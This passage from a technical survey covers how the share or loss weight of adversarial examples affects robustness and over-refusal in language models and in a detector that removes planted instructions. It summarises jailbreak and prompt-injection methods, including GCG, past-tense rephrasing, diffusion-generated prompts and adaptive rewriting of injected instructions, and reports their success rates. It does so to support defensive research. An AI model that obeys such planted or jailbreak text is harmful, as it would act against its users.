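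They then compared several proportions and recommended 40%, which probably refers to the share of general data, since they had adjusted that before. At that setting, the model handled 93.8% of harmful prompts safely and refused 8.8% of harmless ones. The small test sets used during development had 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts, so these figures match 15 of 16 and 3 of 34. One more error on a harmful prompt would have lowered the safety score by about six points, and the developers say the test cannot distinguish between 30%, 40% and 50%.

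More safety data can make a model less safe. *DataRx* (2026) studies models further trained on school mathematics, which can weaken their earlier safety training. Adding a few safety examples from the Aegis dataset greatly reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With the BeaverTails dataset, safety got worse as the proportion of safety examples increased. *DataRx* attributes the Aegis result to examples that covered too few kinds of risk and the BeaverTails result to poor examples. Settings that improved safety generally also increased over-refusal.

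In the QA-Attack experiment, only clean accuracy reversed direction as the share of adversarial examples grew. In chat models, robustness can also reverse direction, at least when the added examples are narrow or faulty.

### Replacing the share with a loss weight

Continuous adversarial training, or CAT, which Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the slow search for attack prompts by shifting embeddings instead. One update works as follows:

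1. Take a harmful request, a harmful answer to it and a refusal.
2. Shift the embeddings of the request in several small steps, each in the direction that makes the harmful answer more probable.
3. Adjust the model so that the refusal becomes more probable after the shifted request and the harmful answer less probable.
4. In the same update, train on ordinary conversations so that the model keeps answering them.

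Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the objective as

total loss = α × adversarial loss + ordinary loss

adversarial loss = log p(harmful answer | shifted request) − log p(refusal | shifted request)

ordinary loss = −log p(good answer | ordinary request)

Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer, and each loss is an average over its own dataset. Dividing the total by 1 + α does not change which model is best, and it gives the earlier formula with loss weight r = α ÷ (1 + α). The usual setting, α = 0.5, gives r = 1/3. As before, r does not depend on the number of examples of each kind.

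The comparison with a classifier is imperfect because this adversarial loss has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of a harmful answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 lowers the loss as much as cutting it from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4. A model can therefore keep reducing its total loss by making harmful answers less likely, long after it refuses reliably. To prevent this, Fu and Wang stop counting improvement beyond a cut-off. Where the cut-off is set affects the balance between safety and ordinary answers, as r does.

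### Why shifted embeddings protect against words

CAT trains a model on shifted embeddings, but an attacker can change only the text, so it is not obvious why CAT works. Fu and Wang analyse a much simpler model, a linear transformer that reads worked examples of a rule and applies the rule to a new input. The attacker alters some of the worked examples. Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the resulting error that falls as the embedding shifts used in training get larger.

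Their solution also implies a cost. With single numbers as inputs, many worked examples and a fixed scale for the embeddings, the trained model multiplies the correct answer by

s² ÷ (s² + ε²)

where s is the typical size of an embedded input and ε is the largest shift allowed in training. If ε is half of s, the model's answers on clean inputs are 20% too small. If ε equals s, they are half of what they should be. The size of the shifts can thus trade accuracy for robustness even if the loss weight stays the same. All this holds for a linear model, and an upper limit on the error can fall without the error itself falling.

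Fu and Wang found that adversarial training made real chat models much worse at answering ordinary requests. The next table shows how often an AI judge preferred each model's answers to such requests over those of an older OpenAI model, adjusted for length, and how often GCG, the attack that appends optimised tokens, succeeded. ER-CAT is their own version of the training, which adds a penalty for uneven scaling in the embedding matrix. All figures are percentages.

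| Model | Preferred, original | Preferred, CAT | Preferred, ER-CAT | GCG, original | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 | 84.6 | 12.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 | 74.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 41.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 | 11.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 | 71.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
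| Gemma-2B | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 | 41.8 | 18.0 | 16.0 |

CAT lowered the preference score by 14 to 75 points. Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better trade-off, but they also changed α from 0.5 to 0.1, which lowers the loss weight from 33% to 9%. The lower weight alone might explain Vicuna's much better answers and slightly weaker defence. It cannot explain all the results, since Llama-2 became harder to attack and Llama-3.1 gave worse answers.

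They did vary the strength of the new penalty, from 0.2 to 1.0, and found no consistent pattern. They suspect that their optimiser, AdamW, cancels much of the effect by rescaling the updates. That is possible for a penalty that acts only on the embedding matrix, but rescaling would not generally cancel a change in the balance between adversarial and ordinary loss, because both losses affect the same parameters.

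### CAT, MixAT and DAT

MixAT (2025) combines embedding shifts with attacks that rewrite the prompt. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that such methods still cover too little of what people might type. A model may resist an optimised attack but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense.

Their method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document. They give it a harmful answer and let it write prompts that could have come before. For each of 100 kinds of harmful request, they generate 1,000 prompts, keep the 16 most effective and then apply CAT to them. They tested the methods on 100 other harmful requests, with these results in percent:

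| Model | Training | GCG success | Inpainting success | Success of any attack | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 39 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 4 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 4 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 92 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 | 78.9 |
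| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 9 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 5 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 5 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 | 77.3 |

All three methods made the models refuse many more harmless prompts. On Llama-3, over-refusal rose from 34% to about 54%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell by at most 2.6 points, so a developer who checked only this exam would have missed most of the damage.

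DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from the Inpainting attack, which uses a diffusion model to write prompts, as DAT's own training does. Among the other four attacks, the highest success rate against Llama-3 was 13% for CAT, 8% for DAT and 4% for MixAT. The test requests were different from the training requests, so DAT's advantage did not come simply from memorising them. But as with word-substitution attacks, training on attacks written one way helps most against attacks written the same way. When Llama-3 was trained on the diffusion prompts without shifting embeddings, an attack that scrambles words and capital letters succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 0% when the embeddings were shifted.

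Hu and colleagues used half ordinary data in their standard runs of both CAT and DAT. They then varied the weight on ordinary data and the number of steps used to shift the embeddings, and found a trade-off between answering harmless prompts and resisting the Inpainting attack. DAT was more robust than CAT or MixAT at the same level of helpfulness. However, their CAT is a modified version, and they again measured robustness with the attack that resembles DAT's training.

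Raising the number of diffusion prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16 cut Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%, while the percentage of harmless prompts answered stayed around 40%. If ordinary data remained half of the training data, the adversarial share did not change. The quality of the prompts mattered even more than their number. At equal helpfulness, a model trained on the 16 least effective prompts resisted 39% of attacks, compared with 78% for the 16 most effective and 46% for a single effective one.

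### Giving harder examples more weight

A loss weight can also differ from one adversarial example to the next. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, introduce WARDEN, which leaves the attack unchanged and gives more weight to the examples the model handles worst. An example with loss L gets a weight proportional to

e^(L ÷ t)

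where t is a positive number that controls how strongly the weights differ. Take two examples with losses of 1 and 2. With t = 10, the harder one gets 52% of the weight. With t = 1 it gets 73%, and with t = 0.2 more than 99%. The weights always add up to one, so WARDEN redistributes influence among the adversarial examples without giving them a larger loss weight as a group.

WARDEN either learns t during training or recalculates it for each batch. Zhang and colleagues applied WARDEN to CAT, MixAT and CAPO. CAPO is a related method that penalises departures from the original model instead of using ordinary data. The table shows some of their results in percent, with attack success averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

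| Model | Training | Attack success | Harmless-query score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10.0 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT, WARDEN (calculated) | 5.8 | 95 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.3 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT, WARDEN (learned) | 0.0 | 65 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT, WARDEN (calculated) | 4.5 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 3.1 | 90 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT, WARDEN (learned) | 1.3 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6 | 97.5 |
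| Zephyr-7B | CAPO, WARDEN (calculated) | 12.1 | 47.5 |

WARDEN lowered attack success in most comparisons, but it sometimes also sharply lowered scores on harmless queries. Zhang and colleagues single out the version of Llama-3 that scored only 65% on these queries, but Zephyr scored lower, falling from 97.5% to 47.5%.

The smaller differences mean little, because the team used 40 harmful requests and 40 harmless ones. They tested two versions of Llama-3 trained with CAT, one published by other researchers and one they trained themselves. GCG succeeded on 1 of the 40 harmful requests against the published version and on 9 against their own. The published version answered 85% of the harmless requests well, compared with 100% for their own. These two versions of the same method differed by more than most of WARDEN's improvements.

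Zhang and colleagues also varied how unequal the weights could become when training Mistral with CAPO. Attack success was lowest at a moderate setting and rose again when the weights became too uneven, which they attribute to training on too few hard examples. General ability hardly changed. A moderate amount was best here too, but this result concerns robustness, and the number of adversarial examples stayed constant.

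### A detector trained at ten loss weights

The most fine-grained comparison of loss weights concerns a filter that protects a generative model. An AI agent that reads web pages or emails may encounter planted instructions, such as to send money to an attacker. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) trained a small network to score each sentence and delete suspicious ones before the agent reads the text. The score depends on the sentence itself and on how much it changes the embedding of the user's request and the surrounding text. Deleting harmless sentences may prevent the agent from completing its task, so task completion is used in place of clean accuracy.

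The training objective is the earlier formula, with r as the weight on adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues made these examples by shifting embeddings or by having a language model paraphrase the planted instructions. They tried ten weights from 0 to 0.4 and averaged three training runs at each weight above 0.

The tests of the detector used GPT-4o-mini as the agent on two sets of tasks, AgentDojo and the more complex AgentDyn. The fixed attack always uses the same wording. In the adaptive attack, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites the planted instruction over six rounds, using the results of each attempt against the defended agent. The table shows percentages for the version with shifted embeddings. Completion is measured on tasks without an attack.

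| Loss weight | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDojo, adaptive success | AgentDyn, tasks completed | AgentDyn, fixed success | AgentDyn, adaptive success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 65.8 | 52.5 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 35.1 |
| 0 | 57.6 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.001 | 58.3 | 7.6 | 27.3 | 2.9 | 10.7 |
| 0.005 | 57.7 | 6.6 | 26.3 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| 0.01 | 49.4 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.05 | 44.0 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
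| 0.1 | 44.0 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 44.0 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 41.5 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Most of the change occurred at weights that the classifier studies did not test. As the weight rose from 0.005 to 0.05, AgentDyn completion fell from 26.3% to 7.0%, and adaptive attack success fell from 8.1% to 2.9%. Raising the weight above 0.05 added almost no security. At a weight of 0.3, the agent could complete almost none of the AgentDyn tasks.

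The fixed attack never succeeded on AgentDojo at any weight, including 0, so testing with it alone would have wrongly suggested that adversarial training was unnecessary. Adversarial training showed a benefit only against the adaptive attack.

The drop on AgentDyn from 36.7% to 27.3% at a weight of 0.001 needs a different explanation. The detector with a weight of 0 received no further training, while all the others trained for three more epochs, so the extra training may have caused the drop. It could also be due to chance, since AgentDyn has only 60 tasks and the standard error is about six points. When Liu and colleagues changed the score at which the original detector deletes a sentence, task completion fell to 18% with a stricter filter and 23% with a more lenient one. A more lenient filter should delete less and help the agent, so the 36.7% looks like a lucky result. Training another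 detector for three epochs with a weight of 0 would separate the two explanations.

Paraphrased examples produced a similar trade-off. At a weight of 0.05, they reduced adaptive attack success on AgentDojo to zero, and the agent completed 41.7% of tasks. At 0.1, completion fell to 24.6%, and the agent completed no tasks on AgentDyn.

The best weight also depended on the kind of task. For banking, a higher weight made attacks much less successful, and the model completed almost as many tasks. For work on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, a higher weight greatly reduced the number of completed tasks and improved security only a little. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend a weight near zero for GitHub and a much larger one for banking, and they advise developers to choose the weight using examples from their own application.

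## Whether the best share can be predicted

Ni et al. and Li et al. both say that researchers have to find the best share by experiment. This takes many training runs, so several teams have looked for alternatives. Some learn the weights on different parts of the loss during training. Others train one component on clean text and another on adversarial text, then adjust the mix of the two for each input. Developers of large models fit a curve to many small training runs and use it to predict the best data mixture for a large run.

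### Why a published value does not carry over

Published choices range from near zero to half. Kurakin and colleagues chose half for photographs, the turning point in the QA-Attack experiment was 30%, and *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* recommends 20%. For the detector of planted instructions, the best loss weight on GitHub tasks was near zero.

*GR-SAP* (2026) chose 10%, also by trial. It adds safety examples when a chat model is learning a new task, so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests. At a mixing ratio of 0.1, OLMo2's harmfulness score on a set of jailbreak prompts fell from 2.94% to 1.67% after training on school mathematics. As the ratio approached 0.3, harmfulness usually rose again, and for Llama 3 it went from 0.86% to 8.07%.

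The best share probably depends on how often the attack makes an example's label wrong, the size of the model, the amount of clean data, whether adversarial examples are added to the clean ones or replace them, and which test measures robustness.

### Longer training can undo robustness

The best share also depends on how long training lasts. In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) trained BERT on SST-2 for 100 epochs with FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, three methods that shift word vectors. They tracked the model's loss under an attack that shifts the vectors in ten small steps. On the training sentences, this loss fell almost to zero within a few epochs, but on the test sentences it kept rising. They call this robust overfitting and attribute it to memorisation. The model resisted new ten-step attacks on its training sentences, but its accuracy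 fell sharply when the attack took more steps than it had in training.

Two standard remedies for overfitting did little. Weight decay, which keeps the model's parameters small, did not stop the rise. Very strong dropout did, but accuracy under attack stayed low. A third remedy, flooding, worked better. It replaces the training loss J with

|J − b| + b

where b is a small number called the flooding level. While J is above b, the formula changes nothing. If b is 0.1 and J falls to 0.04, the formula gives 0.16, and reducing that number means raising J again. The loss therefore hovers around 0.1, and the model never fits all its adversarial examples perfectly.

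With flooding, the loss under the vector-shifting attack stopped rising for all three methods, and accuracy under that attack improved. The results against TextFooler were mixed. The table gives clean and after-attack accuracy in percent, with b at 0.1.

| Training | BERT, SST-2, clean | BERT, SST-2, TextFooler | DeBERTa, AG News, clean | DeBERTa, AG News, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0 | 7.0 | 93.1 | 12.6 |
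| FreeLB | 92.3 | 8.9 | 95.2 | 26.0 |
| FreeLB with flooding | 92.7 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 26.6 |
| TAVAT | 92.7 | 14.6 | 91.9 | 25.6 |
| TAVAT with flooding | 93.6 | 11.2 | 93.6 | 21.1 |
| InfoBERT | 92.3 | 6.3 | 93.9 | 27.5 |
| InfoBERT with flooding | 93.4 | 6.8 | 94.9 | 29.5 |

Flooding raised accuracy under TextFooler attacks by 0.5 to 3 points for FreeLB and InfoBERT but lowered it by 3 to 5 points for TAVAT. Zhu and Rao do not establish why. Flooding without adversarial training did not reliably make BERT more robust.

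These methods shift the vectors of every training example, so the experiment could not vary the share. But a model can memorise added texts too, especially if the researchers generated them only once. After twelve epochs it has seen each of them twelve times, so the share that looked best after three epochs may no longer be best.

### How often attacks are expected

Even with perfect measurements, the best share depends on w, the proportion of inputs that will come from attackers. The table shows how much w can matter, using the ELECTRA-small results for the original pool of adversarial examples. Expected accuracy, in percent, is clean accuracy weighted by 1 − w plus after-attack accuracy weighted by w.

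| Share | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| 10% | 63.5 | 63.9 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 63.8 | 64.7 | 65.6 | 66.6 |

Retraining with a 20% share cost 15.31 points on clean questions and gained 12.58 on adversarial ones. It therefore pays only if w exceeds

15.31 ÷ (15.31 + 12.58) = 0.55

A 10% share is never the best choice. It beats 20% only when w is below 0.28, and in that range not retraining is better than either. On both kinds of question, shares of 30% and above did worse than not retraining.

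Few developers expect more than half of their inputs to be attacks, but an error under attack may do more harm than an ordinary one. With one attack in every ten inputs, the 20% share would be worthwhile only if an error under attack did about eleven times as much harm as an error on a clean question.

The ELECTRA project's data problems make these figures unreliable. Clean training data probably shrank as the share rose, which would exaggerate how much retraining hurts performance on clean examples. The method of calculation is still sound, and it gives a very different answer for Jia and Liang's experiment, where retraining lowered BiDAF's F1 by 0.7 points on clean questions and raised it by 35.6 points under AddSent. With those figures, retraining improves overall F1 once 2% of questions are attacks.

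### A sound search

A search that avoids most of the problems in the published sweeps could run as follows:

1. Choose a grid of shares, such as 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%.
2. Train every model for the same number of steps. At a share of zero, repeated clean examples or ordinary paraphrases can fill the places of the adversarial ones.
3. Train several models at each share with different random seeds. Five seeds and seven shares make 35 runs.
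4. Attack each model afresh on a validation set, and use those results to choose the share. Keep the test set for the final measurement.
5. Plot clean accuracy and after-attack accuracy against the share, with the spread between seeds, and choose a share for the expected value of w.

If all runs have the same total number of training steps, those with a higher adversarial share have fewer steps on clean text. A second set of runs with equal numbers of clean steps would show whether this difference affects the results.

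The separate test set is needed because the highest of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck. If seven shares were equally good and each measurement had a random error of half a point, the top-scoring share would look about 0.7 points better than it was.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* came close to this design by varying general data from 10% to 60% of the safety training mixture. All six runs kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, and only the amount of general data changed. But this meant that the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500, so the last run probably took more than twice as many steps as the first. The model handled all 16 harmful test prompts safely up to 30% general data, then failed on one at 40%, two at 50% and one at 60%.

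A search may identify only a range of good shares. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studied how to divide a budget for human annotation between two stages of training. The best division for a small model was sometimes wrong for a larger one, but the range of nearly optimal divisions carried over much more reliably.

### Learning the weights during training

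The loss weight r cannot simply be optimized during training. For any given model, the total loss (1 − r) × clean loss + r × adversarial loss is a straight line in r, so its lowest and highest values are at the two ends, r = 0 and r = 1. Adversarial examples usually have the higher loss, so minimizing the total loss over r would set r to 0 and remove them from training, while maximizing it would set r to 1 and remove the clean examples.

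Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, let training learn a different set of weights. They shift word vectors in k small steps, and they show that the resulting loss is approximately

adversarial loss = clean loss + (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₖ²) ÷ α

where δ₁ to δₖ are the shifts and α is the step size. The usual adversarial loss therefore already contains the clean loss, which makes it hard to balance the two precisely. They separate them in a new objective:

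total loss = clean loss + β × (v₁δ₁² + v₂δ₂² + … + vₖδₖ²) ÷ α

The weights v₁ to vₖ add up to 1. Training adjusts them to make the loss as high as possible while adjusting the model to make the loss low. However, the team fixes β, which sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness, in advance. They leave the effect of other values to future work, so their method still requires choosing a balance.

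On SST-2, the learned weights improved robustness at little cost. The table gives percentages for BERT, and PGD is the basic multi-step method.

| Method | Clean, original | Clean, learned weights | TextFooler, original | TextFooler, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.1 | 89.0 | 13.0 | 16.1 |
| FreeLB | 92.2 | 91.6 | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| TA-VAT | 91.4 | 91.5 | 11.9 | 18.5 |

On the longer texts of IMDB and AG News, accuracy under TextFooler fell in four of six comparisons. Adding TextFooler examples to the SST-2 training data had a much larger effect than learning the weights. With both the added examples and learned weights, the PGD version reached 52.5% accuracy under TextFooler. Zhu, Liu and colleagues suspect that TextFooler examples reveal the attacker's list of replacement words. They did not vary the number of added examples.

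### Mixing two models for each input

Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, avoid choosing a share for the training data. Their method, AdpMixup, uses adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. They train one adapter on clean examples only and another on adversarial examples only. For each new input, the model uses

original parameters + β × clean adapter + (1 − β) × adversarial adapter

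Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how certain each adapter's prediction is. The clean adapter's predictions tend to be uncertain on adversarial examples, which lowers β and gives the adversarial adapter more influence. Nguyen and Le measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 0.06 for a prediction of 99% against 1% and 0.67 for 60% against 40%. They place each value on a scale from the lowest to the highest entropy among 100 training examples, then average the results for the two adapters.

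The next table gives their average accuracy in percent over five datasets, against word-substitution attacks whose examples they had used in training.

| Training | RoBERTa, clean | RoBERTa, attacked | BERT, clean | BERT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean examples only | 91.7 | 49.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| Adversarial examples only | 55.7 | 69.8 | 61.3 | 69.2 |
| Both in one training set | 89.8 | 65.6 | 81.8 | 61.1 |
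| Two adapters, equal mix | 90.6 | 66.7 | 82.4 | 64.6 |
| AdpMixup | 91.6 | 71.4 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

For RoBERTa, training on clean and adversarial examples together raises overall accuracy once about 11% of inputs are attacks. AdpMixup does so from about 0.5%, because it loses only 0.1 points on clean text. RoBERTa with AdpMixup adapters for three known attacks scored 91.6% on clean text and 69.1% on word-substitution attacks not used in training, compared with 86.1% and 64.0% for ordinary training on the same three attacks.

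Nguyen and Le say they tested on adversarial datasets, which suggests fixed sets rather than fresh attacks on the finished system. This matters because most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, when the classifier is still unsure. An attacker who instead kept changing words until the clean adapter was confidently wrong might get a high β and largely bypass the adversarial adapter. AdpMixup also needs extra computation for each prediction, which increases with the number of known attacks.

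### Predicting a mixture from small runs

The developers of a large language model have to decide how much of its pretraining data should be web text, code, books and so on. They cannot afford to train the full model on many different mixtures, so some use data-mixing laws. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, survey these methods. In one of the earliest, researchers train small models on different mixtures and fit an exponential curve to the loss on each kind of validation text. With only two ingredients, the curve is

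loss = c + a × e^(t × s)

where s is the share of one ingredient and the small runs determine c, a and t.

An invented example shows how this could work for adversarial retraining. Suppose runs at shares of 0, 10 and 20% give the losses in the first three rows below. With each further 10 percentage points, clean loss then rises by twice as much as in the previous step, and adversarial loss falls by half as much. Continuing this pattern gives the predictions for 30% and 40%.

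| Share | Clean loss | Adversarial loss | Expected loss, w = 0.1 | Expected loss, w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 1.40 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 30%, predicted | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| 40%, predicted | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

The best of these shares is 20% if a tenth of inputs are attacks and 30% if three tenths are. However, the curve for clean loss can only rise or only fall, so it could not reproduce the peak near 30% that Ni et al. and Li et al. report.

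A newer law allows for such a turn. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied mixtures of a scarce ingredient and a plentiful one, such as a little German text and unlimited English. In more than 2,000 training runs, they found that overfitting depended on how often the model saw the scarce text:

repetitions = share × total training tokens ÷ number of different scarce tokens

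With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German in the training data was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters but only 1.9% for one with 539 million. Each model was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger one was trained on five times as much text. If both figures are for complete runs, the German text was repeated about 20 times in each. If adversarial examples behave similarly, a developer with a fixed pool of them might do better to copy the number of repetitions from an earlier study than the share.

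Predictions from these laws are still imprecise. When Sedova and colleagues used their own law to choose a mixture, they typically wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mixture they had found. Using a law that ignored repetition wasted 88%. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used models with one million parameters to rank 64 mixtures for models with one billion. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.37 for a simple linear method and 0.77 for the paper's own method.

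The best mixture can also change with scale. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicts that small models do best with a larger fraction of high-quality data and that large models benefit more from variety. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) takes model size into account, and its predicted mixtures beat the alternatives on models with up to 55 billion parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) casts doubt on such predictions, because a lower loss does not reliably mean a more capable model when the data changes.

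Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) traced the uneven results of earlier methods to inaccurate estimates of the laws' parameters. Their method, Aioli, re-estimates the parameters and adjusts the mixture during training. This might suit adversarial retraining, since a model's weaknesses change as it learns.

### No mixing law for adversarial data yet

No one appears to have fitted a data-mixing law to adversarial examples. This is difficult partly because these laws predict loss on fixed validation texts, but a re-attack test produces different texts for every model. Loss on a fixed set of adversarial examples would be easier to predict but could greatly overstate robustness.

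For a small classifier, a mixing law might also take more compute than a direct search. *Chameleon* (2025) bases its compute estimate for the original method on 20 mixtures and four model sizes, which would mean 80 runs if every size needed every mixture. The search described above takes 35 runs. A law would be more useful for a large chat model, where a single run takes a lot of compute.

The closest existing work predicts how much adversarial training a model needs, not what share of the data should be adversarial. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) makes this prediction for image classifiers from computation, model size and the quality of the training images. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed Howe and colleagues' results for Pythia classifiers. The computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grew in proportion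 to the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times as large would need about four times as much adversarial training.

Those results cannot show which share is best. Every model followed the same schedule of rising shares, so the effect of a higher share cannot be separated from the effect of longer training. Repeating the experiment with several constant shares at each model size would separate the two effects and provide the data for a first mixing law.
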